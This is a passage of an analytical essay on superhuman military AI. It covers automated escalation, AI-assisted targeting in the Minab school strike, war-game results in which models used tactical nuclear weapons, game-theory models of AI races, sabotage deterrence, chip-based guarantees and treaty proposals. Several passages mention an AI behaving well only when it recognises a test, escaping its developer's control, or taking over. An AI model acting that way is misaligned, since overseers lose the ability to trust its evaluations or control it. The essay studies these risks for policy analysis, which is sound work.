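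The standard comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a leading index of American shares lost hundreds of points within minutes and soon regained most of them. Automated traders had reacted to a large sale and then to one another. A five-second pause in an important futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that war has no equivalent of such "circuit breakers". No body like an exchange has authority over both armies, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

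Weapons take time to reach their targets, and armies run out of them, so a physical battle would grow more slowly than the formula suggests. Cyber operations have fewer of these limits, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there. Automated fighting has existed on a small scale since at least the 1980s, in ships and air-defense batteries that can shoot down missiles too fast for people to handle. These systems have rarely fought in automatic mode, but the American Patriot system was still involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

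Governments could choose to keep people in charge of everything larger than this, but a rival may not. Scharre recalls Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how America would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but faster ones. *Hyperwar* warns that people might still choose to start a war but be unable to control its escalation or end it when they wanted. Scharre thinks it would probably take decades to reach that point. He made that estimate before AI progress accelerated in 2026, although armed forces have not sped up nearly as much.

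A crisis could also move too fast even if people still made every decision. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could speed up the exchange of threats and overwhelm leaders with information. Even if the analysis were better, leaders would then have more of it than they could use.

### Petrov's false alarm

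In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when a warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. His instructions were to report the attack to his superiors. But he had a "funny feeling" about the alarm and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He correctly judged the alarm to be false.

Petrov's case shows that an automated warning can be wrong and that a person free to doubt it can catch the mistake. It doesn't show that most officers would have done the same, or that a report would have led to war, since Petrov's superiors might also have had doubts. It is also weak evidence that an AI would have failed, because the argument about the number of missiles is simple enough for a present language model to make if its designers let it question the sensors. An officer's hunch could just as easily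 have been wrong.

Simple arithmetic supports Petrov's caution. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. Then only about 1% of its alarms are real. In a grave crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be 1%, about 91% of its alarms would be real. A human or machine interpreting an alarm therefore has to account for how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

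AI has no good way to learn to predict a surprise nuclear attack. Scharre points out that nobody has training data for one, so engineers could not check whether a system that predicted a 70% chance of an attack was right. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to predict an American attack with a computer system called VRYAN, which used clues such as stocks in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports even if the reports meant nothing, and they filled the system with useless data. A much more intelligent AI might have noticed that the reports were bad, but it would still have had no good data to use instead.

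### Who may order a nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 Arms Control Association fact sheet for recent assurances of this kind, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep them. They think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, perhaps because it feared an attack that would kill its leaders before they could respond.

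A state might also automate its forces to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small dispute may be bluffing, but other states have more reason to believe the threat if a machine will carry it out and nobody can stop it. To gain this advantage, the state must give up the control that the seven governments have promised to keep.

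The promises also leave a large gap, since they cover the decision to launch but not the information behind it. A president might personally order a strike after an AI had identified the attack, estimated the enemy's intentions and drawn up the options. *AI in War and by the Military* describes how human control can weaken under too much data until the person just keeps pressing "accept". A pledge would be stronger if it also required, for example, that leaders have time to consider evidence no AI had filtered.

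### Maven and the Minab school

The most important evidence from actual fighting comes from the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The American forces used Maven, a system that began as a project to analyse drone images and now also helps to choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, which Palantir supplies, helped the forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so people may have spent longer than 86 seconds approving each target. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The time people actually spent on each target matters much more than the total number struck.

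One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The deaths and the heavy use of Maven in the campaign are well established, but the part AI played in this strike is not. Press reports, citing American officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

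Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His ignorance is a problem because a developer that can't find out what its model did in a disaster can't correct the model.

These accounts could all be partly true. The software might have correctly copied a target from an old list, and the person who approved it might have checked it less carefully because the system usually worked. Everyone involved also has a reason to prefer one explanation. Palantir and Anthropic have products to defend, and officials may find it easier to blame a machine than a commander. *AI in War and by the Military* cites a 2012 prediction that people would increasingly hold weapon systems responsible for what they did. Investigators could settle much of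 the dispute with records of what the system recommended, how old its data were, and what the person who approved the strike saw.

Whatever those records contain, Minab is weak evidence about whether AI would start or escalate a war, because governments had already chosen to fight this one. It is more relevant to whether people can supervise a system that helps them attack so many targets so quickly. Scharre gives a more hopeful example. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, satellite images and other intelligence gave the United States a clear view of the preparations. He thinks AI could make surprise attacks harder by improving such warnings. The warning about Ukraine helped its supporters prepare, but Russia invaded anyway.

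### From today's models to superhuman ones

More capable AI would probably correct some of these faults. It should misread its opponents less often and give steadier answers, and it might notice that the intelligence on a target was years old. But greater skill may not correct faults that come from the AI's orders. If a government tells an AI to win and counts only territory, greater skill may make it better only at winning territory. In Payne's tournament, Claude won the most games and also used tactical nuclear weapons in the largest share of games, 86%. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that skill alone brings restraint.

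People already struggle to check recommendations from systems they partly understand, and superhuman AI could make this harder. They would have more reason to trust it, because it would usually be right, but they would be less likely to notice when it was wrong. Good results in war games would also be less reassuring than they are today, because such an AI would be better at recognising a test.

Most of the experiments offered a fixed list of moves, so they may also have missed what a superhuman AI would do best. A very capable adviser might prevent a war by finding a bargain that nobody had listed. The work of Jensen and colleagues contains a small sign of this. They repeated a few arms-control questions that offered a choice between cooperating and not cooperating, but this time let the models reject both options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if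 certain conditions were met.

A better test of the hope that AI will give calm advice would put each new generation of models through the same crises as human experts, let both sides negotiate freely, and score the results by deaths as well as territory. If models became more restrained as they became more capable, even under orders to win, that would be some reason to expect restraint from superhuman AI. If they were restrained only when their orders were mild, the outcome would depend on the governments giving them.

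## Whether rivals can restrain each other in time

A frightened government is likely to give its military AI dangerous orders, so several analysts think the effect of superhuman military AI will depend mainly on what rivals have arranged before it arrives. They have proposed threats, promises, stronger defences, chips that enforce limits, and treaties. Each works only if a state can detect a rival's cheating and respond before AI has advanced too far for the response to work.

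### When holding back pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game in which two countries choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects precautions. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also creates a danger, such as an AI that nobody controls, which lowers each country's payoff by c.

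Leaving that danger aside, a country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains:

gain = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 2. The payoffs then depend on the danger:

| | Danger costs 1 | Danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

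When the danger lowers payoffs by 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would not last. When the danger lowers payoffs by 3, neither country has a reason to break such a promise, because breaking it would yield 5 instead of 6. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, because it would get 3 by accelerating and only 1 by holding back.

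Cooperation therefore becomes stable once the loss from the danger exceeds the gain from cheating. Governments could come to fear an accident more, or they could reduce the gain from cheating. If the winner agreed to share the benefits, so that B rose from 2 to 7, the gain would fall to 0.75, and even a loss of 1 would be enough. Inspections that caught cheating early would also reduce the gain by shortening the cheater's head start.

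Even then, each side needs some trust in the other. A government should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than the gain from going ahead divided by the expected harm from the danger. With a gain of 2, that chance must exceed two in three when the expected harm is 3, and one in four when it is 8. Trust would be unnecessary if a second reckless project made disaster likely enough, an effect that Abraham and colleagues leave out of their basic model. In the example, if the second project added more than 2 to the expected harm, a government would do better to hold back even when its rival did not.

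In this model, if safety researchers reduced the harm done by the danger from 3 to 1, they would make a race less damaging but also harder to prevent. The two countries would probably end up with 5 each, which is better than the 3 they would get from racing in the more dangerous world but worse than the 6 they could have had by cooperating.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round whether to hold back or accelerate, until AGI arrives. Before it does, both earn something from ordinary AI progress, and a country that cheats can expect its rival to accelerate permanently in response. Suppose the loss from the danger is only 1, a round lasts a year, and each country earns 1 a year if both hold back, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. By their formula, the threat of retaliation then deters both countries from cheating as long as the chance of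 AGI arriving in any one year is below 50%. Above that, AGI will probably arrive before the retaliation starts.

A round is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If that took a month instead of a year, a 50% yearly chance of AGI would become only about a 6% chance of AGI arriving before the response. Cooperation in the example would then survive even a 90% yearly chance. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why countries need faster inspection when AI progresses faster.

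Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each chooses to sabotage the other. Adding a "wonder weapon", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repetition can support cooperation in one RAND model and undermine it in another, so a long relationship doesn't guarantee restraint. But both models allow cooperation once the dangers the two countries share are large enough. Root's examples are misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others.

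### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They reasoned that a state close to superintelligence might lose control of its AI or use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so those states would disable the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would not try to get far ahead.

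A threatened state would respond in stages. It would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally attack them physically. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these stages clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid needless attacks. They say that MAIM already exists in part, and that if states would sabotage each other anyway, it is better for them to know the rules.

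The critics doubt that the threat would work. In the spring of 2025, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage probably would not work at all. Rendall and colleagues also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

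The most detailed objections come from three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates them in a 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. *Seeking stability* argues that the last stage of the threat is hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Finally, each side has a reason to hurry, because a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

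A defender of MAIM could reply that the early stages need no missiles. Spoiling one important training run might be enough, and the saboteur could deny it. But a government that suspected sabotage could keep copies of its work in several places and start again. Repeated sabotage might slow a project by months without making its owners give up. It could also make them more secretive, so the next attempt would need better spies.

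Rivals would find it harder to restrain each other if an intelligence explosion were fast. Suppose a government needs two months to confirm that its rival has started one and another to prepare an attack. That is quick enough if the explosion takes a year but too slow if it takes two months. The government would then have to attack earlier and on weaker evidence, perhaps against an ordinary research project. Mazarr and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" for this reason.

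Mazarr also thinks the case for MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence rested on second-strike capability, but MAIM depends on each side being able and willing to strike first. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would start with sabotage that might kill nobody. But it does show the main difference, which is that a nuclear power has to respond to a missile attack it can see, while a state under MAIM has to respond to research that may or may not become a threat.

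### Promising restraint and preparing to endure

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate anyone. He accepts that promises alone would not remove the distrust, so he would also have the United States improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough not to fall decisively behind, and above all make itself hard to hurt. It would disperse, conceal and defend its data centres, strengthen its cybersecurity, and train people to keep essential services running after an attack.

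He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". It copes with cheating better than MAIM because a country that can survive a broken promise does not have to catch every violation in time. But parts of the plan can conflict. American investment meant only to keep pace could look to Beijing like racing, and hidden data centres would be harder for foreign inspectors to count. A government that wanted both resilience and arms control would have to show a rival how much computing power it had without revealing how to destroy it.

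Mazarr's proposal depends heavily on progress being gradual. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and thinks that many of its advantages will take years to become useful. If so, no country would gain complete dominance at a single moment. He expects the more pressing danger to be a series of separate incidents, such as an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or an AI that causes harm on its own. Attacks on foreign data centres would be little help against these.

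This is plausible for anything that needs factories, as the problems of building new weapons suggest. It is less convincing for cyber operations, where a better model could be useful the day it was ready. Mazarr also recognises that perceptions matter as much as facts, because leaders who believed one side was about to win everything might act on that belief even if progress was gradual. He thinks the preparations for resilience would absorb some of the shock.

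*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that requires even less of the rival. The United States would try to get through the AI race without a disaster, rather than win it or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces as they appeared. An adversary that could not expect a quick victory would have less reason to attack, and American leaders would keep their options open whatever course AI took.

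Rideout doesn't depend on an agreement that a rival could break. It does require good intelligence, because the United States cannot counter a capability it has not noticed. It would also become harder as AI accelerated, because software defences could improve within weeks, while a new power supply or a protected data centre can take years. Military resilience would do little to stop an AI from escaping the control of the company that built it. Rideout would therefore be a useful second line of defence if talks failed, but it is no substitute for slowing down if the greatest danger comes from the AI itself.

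### Chips that keep the rules

A third way to restrain rivals would be to build limits into the chips that run AI, using features called hardware-enabled guarantees. A sealed component on each chip would check each job against agreed rules and either block it or produce a signed record that outsiders could verify. The rules might limit how many chips could work together on one training run, or allow a model to run only after it had passed certain tests. Inspectors would not have to read the model, so each country could keep most of its secrets.

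The same chips could in principle help preserve a balance of power. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 40% of the world's advanced chips for military AI. The chips could track military use and block any above the limit. If one side removed its chips from the system, the other side's limits could end automatically, so cheating would gain it little. This would address the commitment problem more directly than a promise does, because a stronger country would have to defeat the safeguards before exploiting its strength.

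But computing power is an imperfect measure of military strength. A country with better algorithms could do more with the same share, and another could have more drones to put its AI into. Military work would also be hard for the chip to detect, since the same model can design airliners or bombers. A limit on total computing power would be easier to enforce but would also restrict hospitals and scientists.

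Both governments would have to trust the component. China would suspect a hidden switch in an American design, and the United States would worry that Chinese engineers could open the chip and disable the guarantee. Joint design and random inspection of finished chips could reduce these fears, but an AI that could find unknown weaknesses in the component would increase them again.

Replacing the world's chips would also take time. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip carried the guarantee from next January. Chips without it would still provide half of all computing power after one year, an eighth after three and about 1.5% after six. Governments in a hurry would have to fit monitoring equipment to existing data centres instead.

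### Treaties

The broadest proposal is to outlaw war. In 2022 Elias Carayannis and John Draper called for a Universal Global Peace Treaty because they feared superintelligence arriving in a world that still treated war as normal. A state might use the AI to conquer others, or the AI might fight on its own behalf. The treaty addresses the motive for building military AI, which most technical agreements don't. But the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 also renounced war, and its signatories were fighting a world war eleven years later. A peace treaty also gives no way to find or stop a secret AI project, so other agreements would have to provide one.

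In a note that Forethought published as work in progress, MacAskill proposes a convention that would meet when the intelligence explosion begins. Experts would declare that it had started, guided by AI tests, investment and economic statistics. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month after the declaration. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, automated armies and any other urgent issues.

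MacAskill wants the pause to come late enough that leaders can see what is coming and use AI to help them negotiate, but early enough that no country is yet far stronger than the rest. Other states could then still give the United States a reason to listen, for example by threatening to withhold essential equipment. He thinks the United States would probably still make the main decisions, and he compares the convention with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter was largely an American text.

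If AI research were moving ten times as fast as usual, a one-month pause would make a country with a lead of several months give up ten months of progress at the old pace. Its rivals might also use the month to steal models. MacAskill replies that they would gain more by joining the talks, and that the pause would reduce the danger of an attack on the leader. He admits that the plan works best if the explosion takes months or a few years. If it took only weeks, the delegates might arrive after the balance of power had changed.

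The treaties might not last either, because a country that soon afterwards became strong enough to ignore them would keep them only if it wanted to. MacAskill suggests that the convention could require further AI to come from an international project, so that no single country gained that much strength. This would address the problem, but governments would have to agree to it and begin sharing control within weeks. A commenter on the note warns that the experts might declare an explosion that was not happening. After one false alarm, leaders would be less willing to pause again.

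The most elaborate of these plans is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also known as Plan A. It presents its recommendation as a story in which American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the core of the plan as an arms control deal in which both countries regulate frontier AI together, so that each can take time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's six contributors also want AI companies to be more open and more companies and countries to share power.

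Under the plan summarised in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), governments would track 98.5% of AI chips and monitor them at audited data centres. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment. After that, it would spread in millions of copies. The plan assumes that governments have about ten years before somebody could secretly assemble enough computing power.

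The untracked 1.5% might be less dangerous than it sounds. If one government secretly controlled all of it, and the largest lawful project used 15% of the world's computing power, the secret project would have a tenth as much. Parrack estimates that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the secret project would work about a third as fast. It would fall further behind while the lawful project was advancing. But during a three-year pause it could make about as much progress as the lawful project used to make in a year, which might be enough to overtake everyone who had stopped. Long pauses therefore need better inspection than slow progress does.

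In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the plan's claim that verification could work without trust. Each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other side's initial declaration of its chips, and someone would have to settle disputes. Inspectors can show that a country has broken a rule, but they cannot give it a reason to keep the agreement after its leaders or its relative strength have changed. Friedman is right that "trustless" is the wrong word. But arms control has never required complete trust, and a system that made large-scale cheating slow and visible could still be worth having.

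Timing is a more serious weakness. Many of the verification systems do not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop, according to the summary of Plan A. If the United States and China had begun in December 2026, they would have finished between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. A superhuman AI researcher would probably exist by then, according to the AI Futures Project's own latest forecasts. The two governments would need a cruder agreement in the meantime. For instance, they could stop the largest training runs and check the power use of each other's biggest data centres, though this would miss smaller projects.

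Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would go further than Plan A by halting dangerous advances until they can be made safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban some research, but people could keep using today's safe AI. A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips, since a few people can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Even a successful treaty may therefore only delay superintelligence, and its value would depend on what researchers did with the extra time.

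Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed where everything else failed. It needs no inspections, and it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. In the RAND model, however, safer AI also makes racing more tempting, which may limit this benefit. Even so, it would be reckless to keep AI dangerous in the hope of frightening governments into an agreement.

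### Whether China is racing

How much trust an agreement needs depends on what each side thinks the other is already doing. Many American politicians and executives believe that China is racing to superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues find little public sign of it. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act as if it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying behind this story comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in it.

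Mazarr reaches a similar view from reports on Chinese officials' thinking. Most of these reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition rather than a moment of profound strategic defeat. They think using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that freely available Chinese models could win influence abroad. American policy has not been entirely consistent with a race either, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

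One argument for the other reading is that a secret programme would leave little public evidence. Another is that Chinese companies may be moving more slowly because they lack chips, not because anybody chose restraint. The "fast follow" plan fits both readings, since a country that meant to overtake later would behave much like one that was content to stay behind. Some Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented it as a goal in September 2025, and NBC News reported soon afterwards that people in the United States had begun to notice such talk.

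Public evidence suggests that the Chinese government has not been making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first. It is weaker evidence about what China will do next, because much of it dates from before AI progress accelerated in 2026. The evidence that China is racing would become much stronger if Beijing moved scarce computing power from ordinary companies to one closed project, or if leading laboratories suddenly stopped releasing their models.

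American beliefs about China could also help create the race. In the example where the danger counts as a loss of 3, a government that thinks there is a 70% chance its rival will hold back should hold back too, but one that puts the chance at 60% should accelerate. If China then saw the United States accelerating, it would have good reason to follow. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race once the idea that it is already racing takes hold.

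### What one company's delay achieved

AI companies have begun to ask governments to help them slow down. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and several of the company's other founders signed it.

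On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company continued its smaller-scale research but suspended the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one company's large run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. This is not surprising, because the company's own researchers would keep experimenting and its competitors would carry on. The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the delay to reach even a month.

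The delay may still be useful as a signal. A company that gives up six weeks in a close race shows that it is willing to risk falling behind, and its rivals could do the same without waiting for a treaty. But foreign governments cannot easily check what Anthropic does with the time, and nobody has promised to match it. A rule that covered every company would have a much larger effect. In Lifland's model, the compulsory wait that Amodei has proposed would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months.

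Two months would not be enough to build the inspection system that Plan A needs, but preparation could start before anyone agreed to slow down. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft common guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Neither country would have to fall behind to do this. If they later decided to stop, they would need less time to work out how to check that the other had stopped too.

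## How analysts weigh the outcomes

A government deciding whether to build superhuman military AI has to weigh the possible benefits and dangers and reach one judgement. The possible benefits are Aschenbrenner's long lead, Goertzel's guardian and Kreps's shared forecasts. The possible dangers are the preventive war that Katzke and Futerman fear, the armed AI that Turchin and Denkenberger discuss, and the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Analysts have tried to weigh these outcomes by estimating probabilities, listing benefits and harms, writing scenarios, and asking which risks nobody should run.

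Analysts disagree partly because they start from different beliefs about AI. Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. Experts in the dominance camp, such as Aschenbrenner, and those in the extinction camp largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Those in the replacement camp expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce weapons that let one country prevail over all the others. People who expect dominance therefore care mainly about who gets superhuman military AI first, while people who expect extinction want nobody to build it. Many experts hedge between the doctrines, which they can do openly by giving probabilities.

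### Putting numbers on the outcomes

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a LessWrong essay written after spring 2025, argues that a period in which AI rapidly shifts power between countries cannot last long and will end in one of three ways. In a unipolar outcome, one country gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In a multipolar outcome, no country gains such an advantage this century. In an existential catastrophe, humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

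The essay first estimates which outcome the leading AI project will try to bring about, and then how often each attempt will avoid catastrophe:

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance that it avoids catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe. A unipolar attempt does worse because a rushed project would cut corners on safety and because people could misuse the result. In reply to a critic, the essay's writer explained that the most likely scenario is an AI takeover while countries compete or fail to cooperate.

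If u is the chance of a unipolar attempt, and a and b are the chances that unipolar and multipolar attempts avoid catastrophe, then:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

Modest changes to these guesses make a large difference:

| Change to the original estimate | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Unipolar attempts avoid catastrophe half the time | 42% |
| Multipolar attempts are twice as likely as unipolar ones | 42% |
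| Both of these changes | 33% |
| Multipolar attempts avoid catastrophe only half the time | 67% |

These numbers are one person's guesses, and there are no past cases to check them against. The essay argues that unipolar attempts are more dangerous, but its reasons would support a survival chance of 1/2 about as well as 1/4. The ranking of the two routes is therefore more trustworthy than the 58% figure.

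The 58% figure also leaves out some bad outcomes. It excludes global nuclear war, because the essay treats such a war as a setback of decades or centuries, after which people would face a similar choice again. A unipolar attempt can count as a success even if it ends in permanent dictatorship, which the essay considers a serious danger. The chance of avoiding great-power war, loss of control and lasting tyranny must therefore be lower than the 42% left over. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly criticise the common view that everything depends on whether AI is aligned.

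The essay's table also doesn't show that a government could triple its chances by switching from a unipolar attempt to a multipolar one. Suppose that AI advances slowly in a third of possible futures, and that countries cooperate in those futures and no others. Suppose also that three-quarters of the slow futures and a quarter of the fast ones avoid catastrophe, whatever governments do. The table would be the same, but cooperation would have saved nobody. The numbers support a policy of cooperation only if cooperation itself makes people safer, for example by giving them more time for alignment.

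The essay compares routes to power, so it does not isolate the effect of military AI, which could play a part in either route. Its formula still shows what a supporter of military AI would have to prove. Suppose the leading project would be equally likely to attempt a unipolar or a multipolar outcome if superhuman military AI were impossible, and that its prospect raises the chance of a unipolar attempt to 2/3. The chance of catastrophe then rises from 50% to 58%. To cancel that increase, military AI would also have to raise the chance that a unipolar attempt avoids catastrophe from 25% to 37.5%. If it only made multipolar attempts safer, for instance by helping to monitor treaties, it would have to make them completely safe.

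### Listing benefits and costs

Another method is to list every likely effect of a weapon and see whether the good ones outweigh the bad. It has been applied mostly to autonomous weapons, and the result can favour them. If half of those who die in war are soldiers, and robots replaced all soldiers, each war would kill half as many people. Total deaths would then rise only if wars became more than twice as common. If three-quarters of the dead are civilians, total deaths would rise if the number of wars increased by more than a third.

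Robots do not commit atrocities out of anger, and a country can accept compensation for a destroyed machine more easily than for dead soldiers. But robots could escalate a clash faster than people can stop it, and they might obey a ruler whom human troops would have refused. An analyst could reasonably conclude from this that autonomous weapons are more likely to do good than harm, and still worry a great deal about who would control them in a domestic struggle for power.

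The physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches the opposite conclusion. He is a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he argues that a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh the lives of all the soldiers saved. He uses estimates of 0.5–20% for the chance of such a war over the next few decades, and assumes that it would kill one to seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, expected deaths would rise by roughly 500,000 to 150 million.

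Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and a critic in the comments estimated that automation would save about 650,000 lives in thirty years if it prevented a quarter of those deaths. The critic conceded that this would not make up for a 10% increase in the risk of nuclear war, but thought 10% was too pessimistic.

The disagreement depends on how much a new weapon would raise the risk of nuclear war, which nobody can measure. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, an extra risk of 0.065 percentage points over the thirty years would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. Nobody could tell from history or war games whether the weapon had raised the risk from, say, 5% to 5.065%. A list of effects like this helps analysts avoid overlooking one, but its total is hard to trust when one very large and very uncertain item determines it.

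Aguirre also thinks governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AGI. Both technologies could start a secretive race between governments, and both could be dangerous at first because they work badly and later because they work well. Countries that agreed on autonomous weapons would gain institutions, experience and a precedent. He also thinks autonomous weapons are an easy place to start, because few companies yet profit from the kinds he most wants to ban.

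A critic asked whether the treaty banning landmines offered many lessons for AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison. That precedent is mixed, since the Soviet Union broke the convention with a huge secret programme. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that two years passed between a defector's revelation of the violations and the first foreign inspections. Such a delay would be far too long during an intelligence explosion.

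Neither the favourable list nor Aguirre's argument applies fully to superhuman military AI. The largest benefit on the list comes from removing soldiers from the battlefield, which a planning system would not do by itself. The list also depends on the assumption that armies will reject unreliable weapons. This is fair for a robot that fires at its own side in trials, but an AI that behaved well whenever it recognised a trial would pass. The worry about domestic power does apply, and is more serious when one system could direct every unit.

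Aguirre sets aside cyberweapons and AI that helps people with strategy, which are central to superhuman military AI. A ban on small armed drones would give inspectors little practice at finding a forbidden planning system, because the drones are physical objects and the planning system is software. His technical argument about predictability applies better to superhuman AI. Commanders want to know what a weapon will do, but an enemy who also knows can exploit that knowledge. Competition therefore rewards systems that are hard to predict, and a superhuman AI strategist would probably be harder to predict than a drone.

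### Following a story to its end

A scenario can show more easily than a list how several dangers might interact. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, staff at an American company find evidence that the AI doing most of the company's research is misaligned. A Chinese project is only months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the AI, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

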